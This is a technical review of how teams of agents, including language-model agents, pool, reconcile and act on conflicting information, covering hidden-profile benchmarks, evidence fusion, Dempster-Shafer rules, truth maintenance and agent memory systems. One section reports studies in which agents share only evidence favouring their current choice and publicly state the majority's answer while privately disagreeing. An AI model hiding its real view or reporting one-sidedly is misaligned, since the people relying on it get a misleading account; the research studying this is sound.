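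Asking the agents to share information was less effective than forcing them to. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling agents that others might have different information raised the score from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. More discussion did not reliably help, since agents scored lower with 20 rounds than with 15.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to agents not considering what others might know but haven't said. *ToMAS* offers some evidence of this outside the laboratory tasks too. In 39 of the 242 logged runs it examined with coordination failures, an agent had clearly acted without considering a teammate's knowledge, role or intentions. But part of the failure on HiddenBench may come from its instructions, which told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent with so little room will naturally state its choice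 and the main reason for it, which will usually be a fact that all the agents have.

A short protocol worked much better than open discussion. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two facts that mattered to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 4% to 80%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4% to 74%. The protocol didn't tell agents that their information differed. The tasks made sharing easy, though, because each agent had only one private fact. A worker that has read a whole folder of documents has thousands, and can't state them all in two rounds.

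### Newer models and later remedies

Models from 2026 still lose facts in open discussion. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model solved 95% of the tasks when given all the facts, but only 43% when the agents had to pool them by speaking in turn.

Their remedy, also named Consilience, is a controller that decides who speaks next and what to ask them. Before each message, every agent privately reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to choose one of four moves:

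- If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, it asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading option.
- If the agents disagree, it asks the one furthest from the group's view to explain why.
- If the discussion is repeating itself, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.
- Otherwise, it asks the agent that has spoken least for its most useful facts.

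With these rules, teams solved an average of 83% of tasks across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task. On average, the teams did better than agents that had all the facts from the start but did not discuss them, perhaps because facts are easier to use when they arrive one at a time with an explanation. Removing the last move hurt the teams most, which is further evidence that the main problem is getting quiet agents to say what they know.

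Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee. For any one round, it limits the chance that the controller's proposed move is much worse than the best one available, as judged by the controller's own measure of how well the discussion is going. It doesn't cover whether the final answer is right. The system must also try out every possible move before it can check a proposal, which multiplies the computation. A version without this check solved 84% of the tasks across a slightly larger set of models, so the guarantee doesn't seem to explain the method's success.

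Stronger reasoning can make the loss of facts worse, as Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, while the full evidence contains eight for the weaker and eleven for the stronger.

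Each agent could show the others one of its notes in each of three rounds, so there was time to share everything. But the models that reason before answering mostly shared notes that supported their current choice. Suppose all five agents do this in the first round. Each reveals its one finding for the weaker candidate, and every agent now sees a score of 8 to 3 in that candidate's favour. Although all the shared evidence is true, it leaves the agents further from the right answer than before. Agents running GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, shared the deciding evidence more often but used it less well. Teams gained more from discussion in all six models for which Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off or reduced it to the minimum.

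Agents can also hide a conflict by stating the majority's answer when their own was different. Mansuri and colleagues work out how much of this a team can tolerate. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and only a few agents are right. In each round, an agent in this small minority states the majority's answer with probability $c$, and if it does so, it comes to believe that answer with probability $a$. Otherwise it gives its own answer, and this open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer at a net rate $\gamma$. From one round to the next, the size of the minority is multiplied by

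$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The minority grows only if this is greater than 1, which means that

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the right answer can spread only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. In the experiments, discussion generally helped less the further a team was above its own limit. This pattern held on the hiring task, HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a fourth set of questions. In a direct test, Mansuri and colleagues replaced every agent's public answer with the majority's, and nearly all the benefit of discussion disappeared.

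However, the formula leaves out evidence and underestimates how often real teams recover from a wrong start, which happened when agents shared their private facts. The measured value of $c$ also includes agents that changed their minds for good reasons, and the reasoning models' private answers had usually moved to the majority's side too. For these models, the main danger therefore seems to be one-sided evidence, and insincere agreement a smaller problem.

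### Right answers that leave false facts behind

A team can fail to resolve a conflict and still give the right answer. The sales agent's false figure of 100 units, for example, can stay in its records and do no harm until someone orders more than the 40 on the shelf.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured how common this is in questions about patients and disasters. They divided a correct description of each case among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false facts to the information that all the agents shared. The agents had to identify the unreliable agent, reconstruct the correct description, and answer a multiple-choice question. Across seven models and three sets of questions, teams of agents answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but scored 43.1% on the description and identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time.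 On one set of medical questions, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly but scored 33% on the description.

This is probably because most questions depend on only a few of the facts. In two of the models, false facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct answers, but in 61% to 72% of those for wrong ones. Wan and colleagues then took 100 medical cases where the team had answered correctly but left false information in the description. They asked for a fuller plan covering the diagnosis, the alternatives and the treatment. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct description. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between plans, but the original questions had not revealed any problem.

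Splitting information among agents lowers performance even when all of it is true. When Wan and colleagues split the facts among agents without including any false ones, GPT-4o's score on the description fell from 88% to 58%. Its share of correct answers fell only from 94% to 88%, so checking the answers alone would have missed most of the loss.

Their remedy, ReGround, settles conflicts before the team answers. It first compares the agents' private evidence, without the shared information, and uses the other agents' evidence to judge which side of each conflict has less support. Then it checks the shared facts one by one against the agents it still trusts, and removes any that they contradict or can't support. On the same medical questions, GPT-5's score on the description rose from 33% to 79%, while its share of correct answers rose only from 86% to 89%. A company that counts only correct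 answers may see little benefit in the extra checking until it reuses the records for something else.

### Evidence that comes back and counts twice

Reporting can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose the stock agent estimates 40 units and tells the sales agent, which records the figure and later reports it back. If the stock agent doesn't recognize the figure as its own, it will treat the report as independent confirmation. A lead agent makes the same mistake if it counts matching numbers from three worker agents as separate evidence when all three took the number from one document.

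With numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate how much false confidence this creates. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, so a smaller variance means a more precise estimate. Suppose the stock agent's estimate has a variance of 4. If a second estimate also has a variance of 4, the average of the two has variance

$$\frac{4 + 4 + 2C}{4}$$

where $C$ is the covariance, a measure of how far the two errors go together. If the estimates are independent, $C = 0$ and the variance falls to 2. That is right for two separate counts of the shelf, because their errors partly cancel. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first, both have exactly the same error, so $C = 4$ and the variance is still 4. A stock agent that assumes independence will wrongly reduce it to 2.

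The error grows each time the figure goes around. After five rounds, the stock agent would believe that its estimate had a variance of 0.125. Suppose that a real second count, with a variance of 4, then finds 50 units. The correct combination of 40 and 50 is 45, since the counts are equally precise. The overconfident agent gives the new count a weight of only 3% and moves to 40.3, almost entirely ignoring evidence that conflicts with its belief. Dung and colleagues' two agents, which kept believing in a cancelled delivery by citing each other, made a similar mistake with logical rules instead of numbers.

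The most direct remedy is to label every piece of evidence with its origin and count each origin once. This gets difficult in a large network, where an estimate may already blend dozens of others by the time an agent receives it. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann offered an alternative in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997). Their method, covariance intersection, is safe however the errors are related. Given estimates $a$ and $b$ with variances $A$ and $B$, it chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and calculates a combined estimate $x$ with variance $P$:

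$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{A} + \frac{1-\omega}{B}, \qquad \frac{x}{P} = \frac{\omega a}{A} + \frac{(1-\omega)b}{B}$$

For the returning estimate, $A = B = 4$, so $P = 4$ whatever the weight. The stock agent therefore gains no false confidence, however many times the figure comes back.

To see why the method is safe in general, let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the errors of the two estimates. The error of the combined estimate is

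$$e = P\left(\omega\frac{e_a}{A} + (1-\omega)\frac{e_b}{B}\right)$$

The square of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the squares. If the average of $e_a^2$ is at most $A$ and the average of $e_b^2$ is at most $B$, the average of $e^2$ is therefore at most

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{A} + \frac{1-\omega}{B}\right) = P$$

Nothing in this argument depends on how $e_a$ and $e_b$ are related, so the stated variance is never too small.

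The drawback of this safety is that the method gives no extra weight to independent confirmation. Two independent counts, each with a variance of 4, should combine to a variance of 2, but covariance intersection leaves it at 4. For a single number, it can do no better than keep the more precise estimate. It is more useful when an estimate has several parts. Suppose one agent locates a pallet with a variance of 1 along the aisle and 9 across it, and another with a variance of 9 along the aisle and 1 across it. With equal weights, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.8 in both directions, much lower than the 9 that each agent has in one direction. If the agents' errors were known to be independent, standard fusion would reduce the variance to 0.9.

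Language-model agents usually report in sentences, without variances, so a developer can't apply these formulas directly to their reports. Labels of origin are easier to add, for example by requiring each worker to name the document each figure came from.

Covariance intersection also relies on each agent reporting its own uncertainty accurately. If the stock agent reports 40 units and the sales agent 100, both with a variance of 4, at least one of those variances is far too small. The method doesn't detect this, and with equal weights it returns 70 units, still with a variance of 4.

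## Combining conflicting judgments

Getting conflicting judgments to the same agent is not enough. That agent also needs a way to combine them that works despite the conflict, and several standard methods fail at this. Covariance intersection, for example, turns stock figures of 40 and 100 into 70, and the result does not show that the agents disagreed.

### Two pathologists and their average

O'Leary's main example is Pathfinder, an expert system that helps pathologists diagnose about 60 lymph node diseases from what they see on a slide. An oncologist then bases treatment on the diagnosis. Pathfinder is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arcs, with probabilities attached to the arcs. Ng and Abramson's *Probabilistic multi-knowledge-base systems* (1994) describes prototypes that derive a consensus diagnosis of lymph diseases from several knowledge bases. O'Leary took 13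 pairs of expert judgments from their work.

Each pair concerns one arc between a disease and a feature, in this case the quantity of a certain abnormal cell. Two pathologists each spread a probability of 1 over six categories. They nearly agree on most of the arcs, but not on these:

| | Absent | Rare | Few | Many | Striking | Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 7, expert 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
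| Arc 7, expert 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Arc 8, expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arc 8, expert 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Arc 13, expert 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Arc 13, expert 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pathfinder's developers generally averaged the two experts' judgments. For arc 8, this gives 0.30 for "few", 0.10 each for "many" and "striking", and 0.50 for "sheets". Expert 1 thinks the disease always produces sheets of these cells and expert 2 thinks it never does, so the average of 0.50 matches neither expert's view.

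To find such cases automatically, O'Leary proposes the maximal cutpoint, which adapts the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test from statistics. It adds up each expert's probabilities from the left and takes the largest gap between the two running totals:

$$D = \max_k \left| \sum_{i \leq k} p_i - \sum_{i \leq k} q_i \right|$$

For arc 7, the totals up to "few" are 0.41 and 0.80, a gap of 0.39. For arc 13, the totals up to "rare" are 0.01 and 0.80, a gap of 0.79. For arc 8, the totals up to "striking" are 0 and 1, the largest possible gap. O'Leary suggests treating any gap above 0.10 as a conflict, which picks out arcs 7, 8, 9 and 13.

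A correlation test picks out the same four. The experts' probabilities have a correlation of about 0.7 for arc 7, −0.35 for arc 8 and −0.22 for arc 13. None of these is statistically significant, which O'Leary takes as a sign of conflict. But with only six categories, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would flag many pairs of experts who broadly agree. O'Leary concedes that the test works poorly with few categories and assumes a normal distribution.

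Cutpoints need no such assumption, but the threshold of 0.10 is arbitrary. At 0.05, seven of the 13 arcs would be in conflict, and at 0.01, nine would. The result also depends on the order of the categories. Suppose one expert gives red, green, blue and black probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. In that order, the gap between their cumulative probabilities never exceeds 0.1, so the experts agree. Listing blue before green raises the largest gap to 0.2, so the experts conflict.

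O'Leary also considered a measure from information theory, $I = \sum q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, but it is undefined for nearly every pair in the sample because of the zeros. A related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, avoids the problem by comparing each expert with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

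Terms with a probability of zero count as zero. Since $m_i$ is at least half of $p_i$ and half of $q_i$, neither ratio can exceed 2, and $J$ lies between 0 and 1. $J$ is 0.18 for arc 7, 0.69 for arc 13 and 1 for arc 8. For arc 1, where one expert gives "absent" 0.99 and the other gives it 1, it is 0.005. The order of the categories does not affect $J$, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

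### When averaging is reasonable

Averaging has a good defense, even for arc 8. If one of the two experts is right and nobody has any idea which, the chance of sheets is half of 1 plus half of 0, or 0.50. The same calculation gives the average for every other category, so someone in this position should use the averaged probabilities as their own.

It also works well as a hedge. One way to score a forecast is by its squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the rest). Lower is better. For arc 8, the expected errors are:

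| Forecast | If expert 1 is right | If expert 2 is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert 2's | 1.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The average | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

By this measure, averaging never does worse than picking one of the experts at random, whatever their numbers are.

However, the defense covers one judgment at a time, and a network contains many. Suppose expert 1 thinks a disease always causes both a fever and a rash, and expert 2 thinks it never causes either. Averaging each arc separately gives each symptom a probability of 0.5 in patients with the disease. If the network's symptoms are independent given the disease, half of these patients are predicted to have exactly one symptom, which both experts rule out. Averaging the experts' complete predictions instead would give a 50% chance of both symptoms and a 50% chance of neither.

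An average also doesn't show the individual judgments behind it. A figure of 0.50 for sheets might mean that both experts have seen sheets in half of their cases, or that they flatly contradict each other. If they contradict each other, it would be worth looking at more slides before choosing a treatment. It therefore matters when a system does the averaging. O'Leary describes an auditing system whose builders took rule weights from four sources and stored only the averages. Pathfinder's developers averaged when the system ran, so they could keep the original judgments and compare them or replace one.

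### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Averaging is a poor way to combine independent evidence about a single fact. If two independent tests each point to meningitis, together they should make it more probable than either test does alone, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two figures. Dempster's rule, the central rule of Dempster-Shafer theory, can produce a higher figure. In this theory, each source spreads a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of possible answers. A mass of 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion" supports that pair without favoring either one.

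The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict, $K$, and scales up the rest:

$$m(X) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{X_1 \cap X_2 = X} m_1(X_1)\, m_2(X_2), \qquad K = \sum_{X_1 \cap X_2 = \emptyset} m_1(X_1)\, m_2(X_2)$$

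In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which the rule's result seems absurd. Dezert, Tchamova and Han give this version in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*: one doctor assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumor, while another assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Everything else is conflict, so $K = 0.99$, and dividing by $1 - K$ gives the tumor a mass of 0.01/0.01 = 1. The rule makes the tumor certain although both doctors thought it unlikely, and would do so even if each had given it one chance in a million.

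The Pathfinder judgments cause similar trouble if we treat them as two independent reports about one slide. For arc 8, the experts share no category, so $K = 1$ and the rule requires dividing zero by zero. For arc 13, expert 1 favors "many" and expert 2 favors "rare", but the rule gives "few" a probability of 91%.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. R Project's *Zadeh Example* summarizes a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who argued that the result owes more to how Zadeh modeled the situation than to the rule. A mass of zero means that the doctor has ruled the disease out. If one doctor has correctly ruled out concussion and the other has correctly ruled out meningitis, a tumor is the only possibility left. R Project then models the case differently, assuming only that at least one doctor's diagnosis is right. With masses of 0.99 and 0.01, meningitis and concussion each come out at 49.5% and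 the tumor at 1%. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved.

Another reply is to allow for unreliable doctors by moving part of each one's mass to "any of the three". With an allowance of 10%, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 41% each and the tumor 13%, leaving 5% undecided. This looks sensible but depends heavily on the allowance: at 1%, the tumor is still the leading diagnosis, with 40%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* makes the related objection that, although checking the level of conflict is obviously wise, users have no theory for judging beforehand when to trust the result.

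Other researchers changed the rule. Their versions differ mainly in what happens to the conflicting 0.99, as *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* shows for Zadeh's example:

| Rule | Where the conflicting mass goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | To the diagnoses the doctors share | Tumor 1 |
| Smets | To "none of the above" | Tumor 0.01, none of these 0.99 |
| Yager | To "any of the three" | Tumor 0.01, any 0.99 |
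| Dubois and Prade | To the pair of diagnoses in dispute | Tumor 0.01, meningitis or concussion 0.81, each other pair 0.09 |

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit in which each doctor's opinion set the currents through three lamps. When they switched on both halves together, the currents matched the simple average, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and they concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to produce an average regardless of how the two doctors' evidence should be weighed.

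Haenni's reply seems right but incomplete. The rule gives the correct result if both sources are reliable and every zero means "impossible", and a $K$ of 0.99 strongly suggests that one of these conditions has failed. An agent that reports the result without $K$ omits that warning. People and language models also write zero when they mean "very unlikely", and under this rule a single such zero permanently rules out an answer.

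### Telling a conflict from a rare case

The pathologists disagree about the probabilities in a model. Agents can also share a model and report observations that don't fit together. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, devised a measure for this. Observations of one ordinary situation should tend to support each other, so they should occur together more often than they would by coincidence. For findings $x, \dots, y$, the measure is

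$$\mathrm{conf}(x, \dots, y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x) \times \dots \times P(y)}{P(x, \dots, y)}$$

and a positive value suggests a conflict. Suppose the shelf scanner shows low stock in half of all weeks and the sales records show high stock in half, but both happen together in only one week in 64. The value for that week is $\log_2(0.25 \times 64) = 4$.

In their example, Mr. Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off, and a seismometer that responds to earthquakes and to people walking around the house. A neighbor calls to say that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows no vibration. Updating the network only returns new probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake, so it doesn't reveal a problem. The conflict measure is 4.5, which means that the two findings occur together about 23 times less often than they would if they were unrelated.

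Either a finding is wrong or something unusual has happened. To check for the unusual, Jensen and colleagues add a possible cause $H$ to the findings. This changes the measure to

$$\mathrm{conf}(x, \dots, y, H) = \mathrm{conf}(x, \dots, y) - \log_2 \frac{P(H \mid x, \dots, y)}{P(H)}$$

so $H$ can explain the conflict away if the last term is larger than the original measure. Say the network includes a flood, which has a probability of one in a thousand and could set off the alarm. The findings make a flood about 49 times more probable, and the logarithm of that is 5.6. Since 5.6 is greater than 4.5, a flood would explain them. It is still unlikely, at about 5%, but Holmes now knows what to check. He looks out of the window, sees pouring rain, and the probability rises to 84%.

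Jensen and colleagues also used the measure to find a real mistake. They asked the builder of MUNIN, a medical diagnosis system, for a full set of normal findings for one muscle. The measure came to 23.3, and they traced most of it to one part of the network. The builder had given them 200 microvolts for a value that should have been 540. With the correct figure, the measure fell to −1.5.

They could trace the error because the total splits into the conflict within each group of findings and the conflict between groups. If each group came from a different agent, the split would separate disagreements between agents from inconsistencies within a single agent's report. The method can't suggest a cause that the network leaves out. If nobody had thought of floods, Holmes would have had no way to tell a flood from a broken seismometer. Jensen and colleagues also say that more work is needed to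 establish how large a positive value has to be before it matters.

### How one contradiction proves everything

Agents that reason with plain statements instead of probabilities face a more drastic problem. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. Suppose a program pools the warehouse agents' beliefs:

1. The stock agent believes that the shelf holds fewer than 60 units.
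2. It follows that the shelf holds fewer than 60 units *or* the warehouse is on fire, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. The sales agent believes that the shelf does not hold fewer than 60 units.
4. That rules out the first part of the "or" statement, so the warehouse is on fire.

Each step is valid, and the same steps would prove that the warehouse is not on fire. Thimm points out in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2009) that an inconsistency affecting only a small part of such a knowledge base makes all of it useless.

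Thimm measures how inconsistent probabilistic rules are by the smallest total change to their probabilities that would make them consistent. Suppose half of all deliveries come by truck, 60% of truck deliveries are late, and 80% of the others are late. These figures imply that 70% of all deliveries are late. If another agent puts the overall figure at 20%, the inconsistency is 0.5, because the smallest repair is to raise 0.2 to 0.7. The measure also detects conflicts that appear only when several rules are combined, and Thimm uses a method from game theory to calculate how much each rule contributes. The smallest repair isn't necessarily the right one, since the 20% might be the only figure anyone has measured.

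### Keeping the consistent parts

Baral, Kraus and colleagues (1992), in *Combining Knowledge Bases Consisting of First-Order Theories*, avoid the explosion by never reasoning from contradictory statements at the same time. Their example is a murder with two witnesses. John says that the murderer wore an orange coat and no hat, and left in a car he didn't see. Bill says that the murderer wore a dark coat and no hat, and left in a pink Mercedes. Everyone accepts that the murderer wore only one coat. The method has three steps:

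1. Pool all the statements.
2. Find every maximal consistent subset, meaning a set of statements that is consistent but would stop being so if it included any of the others. Here there are two, one without John's orange coat and one without Bill's dark coat.
3. Accept only what follows from all of them.

Both subsets imply that the murderer wore no hat and drove a pink Mercedes. Only Bill mentioned the Mercedes, but nothing contradicts it. The color of the coat remains undetermined. Two of the victim's friends own a pink Mercedes: Jeff, who has an orange coat, and Ed, who has a black one. The police can therefore conclude that one of them did it, but not which one. If they trust Bill more, because he is younger than John and stood closer, they can give his statements priority and suspect Ed.

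The method's result depends on how agents word their statements. If the sales agent reports "there are 100 units" and "they are in bay 4" separately, a dispute about the number doesn't affect the location. If it reports "there are 100 units in bay 4" as one statement, the location is lost along with the number. Baral and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Each new independent dispute also doubles the number of subsets, so 20 disputes produce more than a million.

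### Four values instead of two

The logician Nuel Belnap handled conflicting information by changing the logic itself. According to *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024), he had in mind a computer that answers questions from a database that may contain contradictions and gaps. The computer records separately whether it has evidence for a statement and whether it has evidence against it, so each statement has one of four values: true, false, both or neither. If one record lists 40 units on a shelf and another lists 100, the statement that the shelf holds 40 gets the value "both" because the evidence conflicts, even though the shelf can hold only one amount.

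Combining statements is then straightforward. "Not *p*" swaps the evidence for and against *p*. "*p* and *q*" has evidence for it if both parts do, and evidence against it if either part does. Suppose the agents disagree about whether a product is in stock (both), and nobody has checked the customer's credit (neither). "In stock and good credit" then has the value false, because one agent says the product is out of stock, which is evidence against the statement, and there is no evidence for it, since nobody has vouched for the credit. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) includes this slightly surprising result in a table of combinations and verifies the table's algebra with the proof checker Lean.

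The contradiction about the shelf no longer proves that the warehouse is on fire. There is evidence for "fewer than 60 units, or on fire" and for "not fewer than 60 units", but still none for a fire. Step 4 of the proof fails because evidence against one part of an "or" statement doesn't cancel the evidence for that part. The drawback is that this step is no longer valid anywhere in the logic. If a pallet is in bay 1 or bay 2, and it isn't in bay 1, the computer can't conclude that it is in bay 2 without also checking that its information about bay 1 doesn't conflict.

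Several recent systems apply the idea to language models. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) describes a reasoning program that asks a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses grades such as strong support with weak refutation. The grades are useful because Belnap's four values don't distinguish one doubtful report against ten good ones from an even split. None of these values shows who supplied the evidence or what else depends on it.

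### Labels that record assumptions

Truth maintenance systems record what each conclusion depends on. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, every belief points to the beliefs that directly justify it, and when one fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that depended on it. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice to derive it. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that these labels let a program keep several incompatible views at once and switch between them without recomputing anything.

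Suppose the warehouse program makes two assumptions, that the scanner works and that the sales ledger is up to date:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The shelf holds 40 units | {scanner} |
| The shelf holds 100 units | {ledger} |
| An order for 30 can ship | {scanner} or {ledger} |
| An order for 60 can ship | {ledger} |
| The average of the counts is 70 | {scanner, ledger} |

When the program detects that the first two statements contradict each other, it records {scanner, ledger} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and deletes that set from every label. The average has no other support, so the program drops it. The order for 30 can ship whichever assumption is true, but the order for 60 depends on the ledger, so the manager knows to check the ledger. If the scanner turns out to be broken, the program drops every conclusion that needs it and keeps the rest.

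Malheiro and Oliveira (1995), in *Improving Assumption based Distributed Belief Revision*, distribute assumption-based belief revision over several agents, each with its own truth maintenance system. Agents may disagree about a fact if each has its own justification, and an agent adopts another's belief only when it has none of its own about that fact. But when an agent finds a nogood, a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction, it sends it to every agent that might use those assumptions, and they treat it as if they had found it themselves. This keeps messages short and prevents the team from repeatedly exploring the same contradictory assumptions.

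To reduce communication further, the agents tell each other only whether they believe a fact and leave out the label. The receiver stores the belief as a new assumption and can't check what it rests on. This leaves the team open to the error in Dung and colleagues' example, where two agents kept believing that a cancelled delivery would arrive because each relied on the other. With full labels, both beliefs would trace back to the supplier's confirmation, and the agents would drop them once that confirmation no longer held.

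The University of Porto's *Methodologies for Solving Conflicting Beliefs* describes later work in which each agent keeps its own view while the team adopts a joint one. The designer picks a rule for reaching the joint view to suit the risk. All agents must agree before the system reports that the power is off, a majority is enough to act on a warning about a faulty device, and one agent is enough to raise a serious alarm. The system can also choose a rule by weighing the evidence. It treats an observation as fully credible and an assumption as half credible, and adjusts these values for each agent's reliability rating. That rating rises when the team's decision matches the agent's view and falls when it doesn't. An agent that is right when the team is wrong therefore loses influence, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

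### Memory systems that keep both claims

Researchers have revived these ideas for language-model agents, because many of these agents' memory systems overwrite an old claim with a new one. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores each claim with its evidence, its time and one of four statuses: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A simple program looks for conflicts between claims, and if rules can't settle one, a language model judges which claim has the better evidence. The losing claim stays in memory with its new status, so the next agent can see that there was a dispute and how it ended.

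They tested LatticeMind on 75 questions, each with three sources that disagreed. The sources had neutral names, so that no label gave away which to trust. All methods used the same model, Qwen3-Max:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97% |
| One agent reads all three sources | 63% |
| Majority vote | 61% |
| A judge picks an answer | 60% |
| Debate | 45% |
| Merging the agents' findings without resolving conflicts | 32% |

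The lead is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. In a separate run on 50 questions, the full system scored 96%. It scored 82% without the model that resolves conflicts and 84% without the program that detects them. The resolving model never runs without detection, so the version without detection resolved no conflicts, yet it still scored about 20 points higher than any rival method had. Much of the gain may therefore come from something else, perhaps from recording each claim with its evidence.

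LatticeMind's advantage was smaller or absent on tasks that were difficult for other reasons. It did best on one of four planning benchmarks, but on a travel-planning test it scored 80%, against 97% for a single agent. These tests had only 10 to 15 tasks each. In a test of memory for the state of a software project, LatticeMind scored 83%, against 70% for the best summary, and most of the gain came on questions about where a fact came from and when it changed. On histories replayed from a real project, it scored 51%, against 61% for a plain summary.

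Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, found that keeping contradictory claims did not improve accuracy. On 282 questions with conflicting information, their system and one that kept only the latest claim both answered 97.5% correctly, because the latest claim was usually right. Only StateFuse showed the contradiction, and it did so every time. When Volkov and colleagues told the system to abstain if a conflict was close, it lost about a third of its correct answers, which lowered its accuracy to 64.9%. Abstaining prevented almost no mistakes, and the system still answered 2.1% of the questions wrongly.

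Caution helped when agents could check a claim before acting on it. In a simulated task where every system had the same limit on checks, those that kept both conflicting claims always succeeded. The one that kept only the latest claim succeeded 60% of the time and confidently took a wrong action in the other 40%. A plain list of all the conflicting values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping the disagreement rather than from the particular design. The benefit also depends on having something to check, and there was nothing to check in the question-answering test.

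All these systems first have to turn ordinary language into claims that a program can compare, and this is their weakest step. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to do each step. On records from software projects it had not seen, the model compared claims and updated the memory perfectly, but it scored only 0.30 out of 1 at extracting the claims. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, with degrees of validity instead of a simple in or out, but in its tests people had marked in advance which memories depended on which. Malheiro and Oliveira's agents did not have to extract claims from ordinary language, because their beliefs were already logical statements.

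## From conflicting knowledge to conflicting actions

Agents often have to act before anyone has resolved a conflict between them. Whether the conflict does damage then depends on both what they believe and the decision they face.

### A meeting that fails

Suppose two delivery robots must meet to transfer a load, either at a bridge or at a tunnel. They can't contact each other, and the team's score depends on where they go:

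| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the bridge | 10 | 2 |
| Both at the tunnel | 6 | 6 |
| In different places | 0 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the bridge is open. If both robots go to the bridge, the expected score is

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$$

which is better than the tunnel's 6 if $p$ is above 0.5. The first robot puts $p$ at 0.9, so it expects 9.2 from the bridge and goes there. The second puts $p$ at 0.3, expects only 4.4 from the bridge, and goes to the tunnel. Each robot has picked the best joint plan by its own estimate and assumed that the other would pick the same one, and the team scores 0. Both would have preferred either meeting place to this result.

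The size of a disagreement poorly predicts the damage it causes. Robots with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 both go to the bridge, while robots with estimates of 0.52 and 0.48 fail to meet. O'Leary's test for conflicting experts, with its threshold of 0.10, would flag only the first pair, whose disagreement is harmless. The damage also depends on the scores. If meeting at the tunnel were worth only 3, the robots with estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 would both go to the bridge, and their conflict would do no harm.

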